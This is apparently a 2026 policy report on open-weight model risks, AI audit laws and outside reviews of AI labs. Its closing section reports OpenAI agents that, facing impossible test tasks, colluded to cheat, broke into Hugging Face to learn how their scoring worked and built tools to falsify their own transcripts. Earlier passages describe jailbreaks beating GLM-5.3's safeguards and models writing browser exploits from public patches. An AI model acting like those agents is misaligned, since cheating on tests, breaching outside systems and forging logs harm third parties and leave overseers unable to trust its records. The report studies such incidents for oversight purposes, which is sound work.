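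Independence is harder to price but may matter more. Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June shutdown, would have kept its platform running if it had built on downloaded weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes an app that diagnoses cassava disease offline for East African farmers and a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language. Such small models are far below a frontier threshold, though, so they are an argument against a general ban but not against the bills now before Congress.

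Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He wrote that forbidding legitimate American businesses to use Chinese models would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, because criminals are unlikely to be among those businesses. He wants mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

But Amodei doubts that broad access generally helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defense takes years. The signers' comparison with open-source software does not address this problem. Volunteers who find a bug in a program can make its users safer by releasing a fix, but if they find a dangerous ability in published weights, an attacker has no reason to install an updated version.

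### What an open model adds to the danger

Much of this disagreement is about what an open model should be compared with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the right measure is marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond that already posed by closed models, search engines and other existing tools.

Their method begins with a specific threat, such as phishing emails or a particular kind of cyberattack. The analyst works out how serious the threat is without open models and how well existing defenses cope with it, then looks for evidence that open models make it worse. The analyst also considers how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the conclusion. The team found that most of the misuse studies it examined had skipped some of these steps and so could not establish how much open models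 added to the threat.

Open models already trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days between the release of each open model's weights and that of the first public closed model with the same score on an index of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in early December, was 64 days behind at release. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind.

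Government testers have made similar comparisons. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that this gap has broadly held since then. In autumn, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

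| Open model | Ability compared | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days by December 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | General | 175 days when the weights came out | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hacking | About 5 months | AISI |

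These figures compare public releases. A closed laboratory may have had an equally good model privately for months before releasing one, so the true gap is probably longer.

### The evidence on cyberattacks

The danger from open models can grow even if their lag stays constant, because the open models of late 2026 can do much more than those of early 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a July test in which models attacked a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

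AISI reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated networks with stronger defenses. These networks are still easier targets than a well-run company's, and neither model completed AISI's hardest simulated network.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested a more realistic threat. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before the fixes reach users. GLM-5.3 worked backward from those fixes to the flaws and wrote attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who loaded a malicious page. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the method worked against six recent Firefox releases.

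An attacker without GLM-5.3 could try a closed model of similar ability, but would have to get past its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude. Researchers at Amazon also found a way past Fable's safeguards in June. Still, a closed service makes an attacker work harder and risk being noticed.

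The marginal risk for hacking therefore looks real. AI Frontiers argued in August 2025 that even the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages, but given the results of 2026, that no longer holds for hacking.

Most of the added risk comes from the first open model to reach a given level of capability, since later models at that level give attackers little they don't already have. When Amazon published Ergo on December 1, a more capable Chinese model had been available for almost four weeks. Withholding Ergo would have inconvenienced Amazon's customers and probably hindered few criminals.

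However, if a legal test of marginal risk compares each model only with the one before it, many small increases in risk can pass and add up to a large danger. The regulator would also need to compare each new model with those available at a fixed date in the past.

### The evidence on biology

There is less evidence on biology, and it is older. Before releasing its open-weight model GPT-OSS in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as good as possible at tasks related to biological threats and gave it a web browser. The model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. It added at most a little to what other open models could already do. This is a good example of a marginal-risk test, although OpenAI designed and ran it on its own product.

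Open models have improved greatly since then. GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of closed models from late 2025, the year several developers added safeguards against weapons misuse. If biology followed the same pattern, an open model with similar biology ability and no such safeguards has been available since June 2026. But overall ability is a poor substitute for a biology test, partly because a developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

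### Whether American limits would leave the field to China

Masnick compares open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Businesses that build on a particular model tend to stay with it, so if American rules discouraged American open models, the world's software would come to depend on Chinese ones.

The best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, and a rule that applied only to American publishers would tend to widen that gap without taking anything away from attackers. The Next Web says that restricting a capable model takes it away only from people who follow the rules, and notes that Anthropic made much the same argument when the government shut down Fable.

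The argument is weaker for a model that would be ahead of every open competitor. If an American company published the weights of a model as capable as the best closed models of December 2026, it would give everyone, including foreign militaries and criminals, abilities that Chinese developers might otherwise need three to six months to match. Withholding the weights could preserve that delay, which is useful if defenders use the time.

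Chinese companies might also stop publishing their best models. They publish them partly to win customers from American rivals, and that reason could disappear if they caught up. Z.ai has already delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cyber risk.

A testing rule could apply to models from any country. American cloud companies and download sites would then have to refuse untested models, so American developers would no longer be at a disadvantage in their home market. People could still download the weights from foreign sites. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because they threaten it too. The alternative is a ban, which Mozilla reports that Washington debated over the summer and rejected.

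### Delayed release

A developer can offer a model through its own servers first and publish the weights later. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. British and American government testers reported preliminary results on July 23, so even this short interval left time for a limited outside check. The testers relied on a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

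Z.ai announced a two-week delay for GLM-5.3 in August to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners helped with the evaluation, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Fasano and colleagues later got past those safeguards at a high rate, which suggests that two weeks of strengthening refusals achieves little.

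A delay is more useful if defenders spend it fixing their own software. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organizations in April, and according to Fasano and colleagues, those organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software in the roughly five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Someone must still write a fix for each flaw and users must install it, so a regulator could set the length of the delay by how quickly important software gets patched.

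### A fixed gap behind the frontier

Some researchers would instead require open models to lag closed ones by a set amount. Under a six-month rule based on Raschka's index, Amazon would have had to wait until December 9 to publish Ergo, eight days longer than it did. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a closed model released on September 1, could not have come out until March 2027.

Such a rule would be simple to state and would guarantee defenders some warning. But the date would depend on which index the government chose, and a model can be close to the frontier in one subject and far behind in another. If the waiting period started when a closed model reached the public, a closed company could also delay open rivals by keeping its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos for good reasons of its own.

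A fixed gap is also not directly tied to danger, since six-month-old models may be harmless in one year and able to design a pathogen in another. AI Frontiers' warning about dependence on a few companies applies here too, although the market produces a gap of several months even without a rule.

### Access for vetted researchers

A developer could also share its weights only with people it has vetted. This would serve many university researchers and security teams, but weights are easy to copy. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

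Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting researchers run experiments there, including ones that examine or change the model's internal workings. This arrangement doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep patient data in its own building. Someone must also decide which researchers get access, and those without a well-known employer may find it hard to get.

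For hacking, delaying a model's release to allow time for patching seems the best of these options, because defenders can remove the weaknesses that the model would exploit. A delay of a few weeks or months would help much less against an engineered virus. If tests showed that an open model could help someone make such a virus even after its developer had filtered the training data, it would be easier to justify keeping the weights private and giving biologists supervised access.

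## Mandatory third-party audits: who checks what, and with what consequences

An audit law lets a developer publish or sell a model without waiting for government approval, but requires an outsider to check the company's work. This makes it less restrictive for open-weight developers than a licensing requirement. But laws that require an "independent audit" can differ in nearly every important respect, including whether the auditor tests a model at all.

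### The parts of an audit

Most proposals let the developer choose the auditor and pay the fee, as American companies do with their financial auditors. An auditor who wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient. A law can reduce the problem by banning financial ties and fees that depend on the result, or it can have the government assign the auditor.

The auditor also needs a standard to check against. The company's own safety framework is the easiest to apply, because the company has already written down what it will do. A limit on how dangerous a model may be is closer to what the public cares about, but much harder to apply.

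An auditor's access determines what they can find. Through the public interface, they see only what customers see, with the safeguards on. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do, and access to the weights lets the auditor fine-tune the model as someone who stole them might. These kinds of access would not reveal that the company skipped a test or ignored a warning, so the auditor also needs test logs, internal messages and conversations with staff.

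The audit report may go to the company, a regulator or the public, though the public version usually has some passages blacked out. A bad finding may lead to a fine or an order to suspend the model, or it may only embarrass the company.

### Checking promises and checking models

Suppose a company's framework promises that biologists will test every new model, and that a named executive must approve the release of any model that scores above 40% on the biologists' questions. An auditor checking compliance would ask for the test records, compare their dates with the release date and interview the executive. The auditor would need patience and some technical knowledge, but very little biology.

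Testing whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen is a separate check that requires biologists, a copy of the model without safeguards and probably several weeks. The two checks can also give opposite results. A company that keeps every promise can still release a dangerous model because 40% was the wrong limit, and a company that skips its tests can release a harmless one.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* draws the same distinction. Its author works at Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of independent verification organizations. The article describes these organizations' work as a "crash test" of the product and complains that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework." The complaint is fair, but the crash-test comparison describes what verifiers hope to do more than what they can do now.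 Car testers drive every car into the same barrier at the same speed, and nobody has an equally settled test for frontier models.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois has the only state law that requires audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315 (the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act), on July 6, 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but requires audits only of "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

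The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large developers don't need a safety framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. A company that first qualifies as a large developer later has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. As the law firm describes them, these rules would not stop an auditor from earning most of its income from one developer, or its staff from moving to that developer the following year.

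The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward.

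Lawyers describe the audit's scope slightly differently. Morrison Foerster limits it to the act's framework requirements, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes an audit of all the developer's obligations under the act. The two readings overlap heavily because the act requires a large developer to follow its own framework. Under the broader reading, the auditor would also check whether the company had reported safety incidents within the required 72 hours.

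The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to get the audit or to follow the framework. Private citizens can't sue under the act, and its penalties don't include taking a model off the market.

### A $600 million company's audit year

A hypothetical Chicago company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It earned $600 million in 2027, its first year above $500 million, so it becomes a large developer on January 1, 2028. It must have a published framework, file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the state agency's costs. Operating without the statement could cost it $1,000 a day.

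The audit requirement starts to apply to the company on March 31, after a 90-day period. In April the company hires an auditor for a fixed fee. In its framework, the company promises to test new models for biological and hacking abilities before its engineers use them extensively. The auditor compares the test records with server logs and finds that engineers used one model heavily for three weeks before the biology tests were finished. A member of the safety team had complained, but no manager had replied. The auditor reports a material deviation from the framework and a weakness in internal controls.

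The company receives the report on October 2, so it must publish it by November 1. The attorney general may sue or decide that the lapse was too small to justify a suit. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, only 0.17% of the company's revenue, and the model stays on sale throughout.

Lawsuits could cost a company more. Cooley, another law firm, warns that audit findings may be used as evidence in litigation and that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators." It advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep lawyers' communications out of court. That is sensible advice for a client, but a company that follows it too eagerly may put less in writing, leaving the auditor fewer records to examine.

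The report may also come too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model. If the company released it in February and replaced it in August, the public wouldn't learn about the missed tests until November. An annual audit is therefore more useful for correcting a company's habits than for catching a particular dangerous model.

### How California and New York lost their audits

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require much the same framework and incident reports as the Illinois law, but neither requires an audit. SB 53 does require large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, though a developer that used none can comply by saying so.

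Both states considered going further. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from the senator's office, presented the July 2025 version of SB 53 as following a "trust, but verify" approach. That version would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill.

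As introduced in 2025, the RAISE Act would also have required annual outside audits. Later rounds of amendments removed this requirement, and ended with Governor Hochul signing the act on condition that lawmakers rewrite it along the lines of California's law.

Both states can still penalize a company for breaking the law, but without an auditor, they will usually depend on an employee willing to report the violation or an official who spots a contradiction in the company's published documents.

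### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among his cosponsors. The bill sorts developers into tiers by training compute, revenue and spending. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Added duties |
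|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | A published safety framework, an annual audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Continuous assessment by an independent verification organization |

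The top tier would probably contain about five companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill targets "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The federal bill's middle-tier tests would cover different companies from the Illinois law. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. The Chicago company would need one in Illinois, but not under the federal bill if it had spent only $900 million over three years. A start-up that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would need neither audit, because the federal bill requires revenue as well as spending.

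The annual federal audit would work much like the Illinois one, with similar rules on independence and publishing the report. The bill would give the auditor access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the job, but the developer could require the auditor to work on its premises and could forbid note-taking or copying. These restrictions would protect trade secrets, but an auditor with no notes would find it hard to defend a disputed finding.

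The fines could be much larger than in Illinois, up to $1 million per day for each violation. If the Chicago company were in the middle tier, its three weeks of untested internal use could cost up to $21 million, or 3.5% of its revenue.

The federal bill would also require reports on more kinds of incident. Illinois counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, a condition the federal bill doesn't have. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody, but OpenAI would probably have had to report it under the federal bill. Illinois would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe.

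### Licensed verifiers

The independent verification organizations in the top tier would judge whether a company's precautions are good enough, which the framework audit does not do. Their assessments would cover models that only the company's own staff use.

To get a license, an organization would have to submit a plan explaining its tests and how it would keep them up to date, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The developer would choose from the licensed organizations, which leaves some room to shop for a lenient one. But an organization could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and been ignored.

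At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have a week to report it. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time.

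The bill defines acceptable risk by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving, for example, weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster would pass if its expected benefits to the public exceeded $10 billion. Many people would not accept that gamble, and in practice nobody could estimate the risk or the benefits well enough to be confident whether a model passes.

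A verifier that found an *imminent* catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. For lesser problems, the bill would penalize a company that failed to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but it doesn't clearly penalize one that replied on time and declined to follow them.

Licensed verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone proved with clear and convincing evidence that willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without this protection, few organizations might take the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity removes a reason to be careful, which the threat of losing a license would have to replace.

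The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology policy group, supports the arrangement because specialists outside government have more capacity and compete with one another. Fathom also expects verifiers to compete in a market. It has an interest in seeing its own idea adopted, but says it takes no money from corporations, including frontier laboratories. Competition would improve the work if clients wanted the most thorough verifier, but some will want the fastest or the most agreeable. The quality of the work therefore depends heavily on how strictly the government grants and revokes licenses.

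Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would have to write most of the rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions. The secretary of commerce would appoint the under secretary, and the bill provides no money for the office.

The assessments would also start slowly. The largest companies would not need a verifier until one year after the first verifier with room for a client gets its license. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and officials took the full 180 days to write the rules, that date would not come before about the end of August 2028. It would keep moving back if no qualified organization applied for a license.

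### Emergency suspension orders

The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of any frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on fresh evidence. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could face up to 10 years in prison.

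The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have to hold it and rule within another 30. The government would have to show that the evidence supported its order. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. The 18-day shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June would have ended before a court could review it.

In other ways, the bill would give companies more protection than they had in June. An order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the suspension. The bill would also be the only legal basis for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, an official who cited another reason, such as ordinary espionage, could still try to use export controls.

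The secretary could suspend a model from any tier, but only the top tier's verifiers would have to report an imminent danger. If the Chicago company's annual auditor found one, the bill would not require the auditor to report it. The company would have to report an incident, but the government might not learn of a danger that hasn't yet caused one until the audit was published months later.

### How the bill has changed

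The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much longer discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, shows that the draft would have formally established CAISI within the Commerce Department and had it decide how much risk was acceptable, with advice from other agencies and outside experts. The July bill instead includes a definition in its text and gives the rulemaking to the new under secretary.

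The sponsors also added the spending tests and the emergency orders, and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. They left out the draft's protections for whistleblowers, which weakens the audits because an employee who fears being fired may not tell an auditor about a skipped test. Trahan said the advocacy group Public Knowledge had improved the bill by criticizing the draft, according to Capitol Releases, and the group now supports it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is more critical of the bill.

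The July bill would block state rules on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the bill's targets. If Congress had passed the bill in that form, the Illinois audit might never have taken place. A company with $600 million in revenue and modest spending would then have faced no mandatory audit.

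Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's later revision would leave stronger state laws in force, so Illinois could keep its audits. The revision appears to have lost the July bill's Republican support.

The original bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September. H.R. 9925, like the MONITOR Act, will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress acts first.

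### The White House's December deadline

On December 3, 2026, the six companies that signed the September accord with President Trump agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If they do, they will have auditors much sooner than any law requires.

By the same date, each company is to announce a timeline for technical controls and form an internal team to monitor model safety. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

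Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor and agree on what it will examine, and Illinois gave developers almost 18 months. The companies could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for finishing an audit. The order of the deadlines is also odd, since the auditors are due a month before the standards they might be expected to check.

The commitments are voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats the accord as a continuation of self-regulation. The accord could still give auditors and companies useful practice before the Illinois requirement begins. But a company that got a bad report in 2027 could replace its auditor without breaking any law.

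### California's plan to assign evaluators

California's AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would have the state assign auditors to large frontier developers instead of letting developers choose their own. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on December 7, 2026. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, describes the auditors as placed inside the companies.

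Developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including AI systems that improve themselves, before using a model internally or releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. Developers would not need a license, but the bill would be much closer to the federal SAFE AI Act than to the Illinois audit because evaluators would be in place before a model was used and the state could suspend the model.

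Assigned evaluators would have no reason to please a client in the hope of being hired again. But California would have to recruit them, and one evaluator might be much stricter than another unless the state gave them a common standard. A company would also have no easy way to replace an evaluator who was slow or didn't understand its systems.

The bill has a fair chance of advancing. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors it, and Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, support new AI rules. The original FRONTIER Act would have blocked the bill's evaluation requirements.

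| Measure | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor checks | What a bad finding can lead to | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | Compliance with the act and the developer's own framework | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Law; audits from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Fines of up to $1 million a day | In House committees; since revised |
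| FRONTIER Act, verification | The developer, from licensed organizations | Whether precautions keep risk acceptable | Recommendations; referral to the government if the risk is imminent | In House committees; since revised |
| White House accord | The developer | Left open | No legal penalty | Voluntary; hiring due by December 31 |
| California AB 1 | The state | Severe threats, before internal use and release | An order to suspend the model | Introduced December 7 |

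### The case for audits over licensing

An auditor can report that the evidence on a model is inconclusive, but a licensing official has to approve or reject the model on the same evidence, and may keep a harmless model off the market or allow a dangerous one. Audits are also less disruptive than licensing when officials are slow, because the developer can keep working during the audit.

These audits also suit open-weight models better. An auditor can check whether a developer tested its model against hostile fine-tuning before publishing it, without asking the developer to control copies on other people's machines. But if the audit report comes after publication and finds the tests were poor, nobody can recall the weights.

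Audits spread power more widely than licenses do. In June a few officials could decide when Fable returned, and they gave Anthropic little explanation. An auditor who dislikes a company can damage its reputation but can't close it down. When an audit is published, even with redactions, customers, journalists and rival researchers can dispute its findings.

Mandatory audits are also familiar. Cooley notes that the EU already requires independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Large companies already have finance and security staff who know how to prepare for an audit, though the auditors will have to learn about AI.

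These advantages are strongest for ordinary carelessness, such as missed tests and weak security, and much weaker for a single disastrous release, which licensing is meant to prevent. An audit can prevent such a release only if it happens beforehand and someone has the power to act on the findings, which would make it much more like a license.

### Auditing a company against its own promises

The Chicago company got a bad report because it had promised in its framework to run tests before internal use. If it had promised them only before public release, the auditor would have found no deviation, even if engineers had used the model in the same way. A cautious company that sometimes breaks its promises can therefore look worse than a careless one that promises little.

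Illinois limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, including risk from internal use. But the developer still decides how much risk is too much. A developer that expects to miss a promise can also rewrite it during the year, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Readers could at least see that the promise had been weakened, though few customers are likely to follow revisions to a safety document.

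In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked that the government, "not AI companies," set the standards. The original FRONTIER Act partly did this by having officials write minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. These minimums could be demanding, or they could repeat the bill's list of topics and leave the difficult numbers to the companies.

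An audit against a company's own promises still has some value. Frameworks are worth little if nobody knows whether companies follow them. Dozens of audit reports would also help officials learn which precautions work in practice, which they need to know to write better standards. A company that has to prove it ran a test must also keep a record of it, which many organizations do badly under pressure.

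Those records are a weak point in the current proposals. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, draws on accountants' experience to argue that oversight begins too late if companies don't record their decisions as they make them. An auditor who arrives in October can't easily reconstruct why a manager approved a model in February. Lawmakers could require developers to log each test and approval as it happens, in a form that nobody can edit undetected. They could also have auditors judge each decision against the framework in force that day, so that a company couldn't excuse a broken promise by deleting it later.

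## What outside audits have found and missed

No American law has yet made a frontier AI developer go through an audit, since the audits Illinois requires don't start until 2028. The closest evidence comes from reviews that companies agreed to. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published two unusually detailed reviews in 2026, about Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

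METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, outsiders have less and less time to assess each one. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

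Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main published calculation, based on a composite of many benchmarks, gives 1.9 times, but other ways of analyzing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

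The most useful finding was that Anthropic's public statement about how much AI had sped up its research was defensible but much more reassuring than its private one. Brinsa compares the two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, which METR could also read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of 2 and wrote that the true figure could plausibly be higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

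METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days after the review came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

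Readers can't check the central estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could list the missing subjects, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not describe what it had seen.

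Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, and someone worried about a race between laboratories might welcome the redactions. But lawmakers deciding whether to limit automated research need the redacted evidence, and they could read it in confidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

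METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but the company dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. California's SB 27 would make large developers report a similar split every month. An auditor checking those reports would need a legal right to the data, because an auditor working by invitation can only request it.

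The assessment shows that outsiders can correct a company's impression of itself. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these estimates little weight, because an engineer who sets up ten experiments in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

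### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI had disclosed the July attack on Hugging Face before it invited outsiders to investigate. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at the company over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board on which the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

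The company had planned to offer a single two-day visit and a selection of about 285 transcripts. It supplied the fuller set after the investigators pointed out gaps in their data. An auditor limited to one scheduled visit would have had to report on the smaller set.

The investigators could explain in detail why the attack happened. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they had to break into a program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another, and worked out how to produce the right answers. But they expected the scoring software to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

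The agents also developed tools for falsifying their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain commands that agents had faked. The fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, and OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to fool. Still, an auditor who relies on a log to learn what an AI agent did could now be misled, because the agent may have falsified part of it.

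OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added. That scope left out the unauthorized message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. The investigators could not assess the company's safeguards or planned repairs. They also could not question the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation would let outsiders run every model involved and search the training data for similar behavior.

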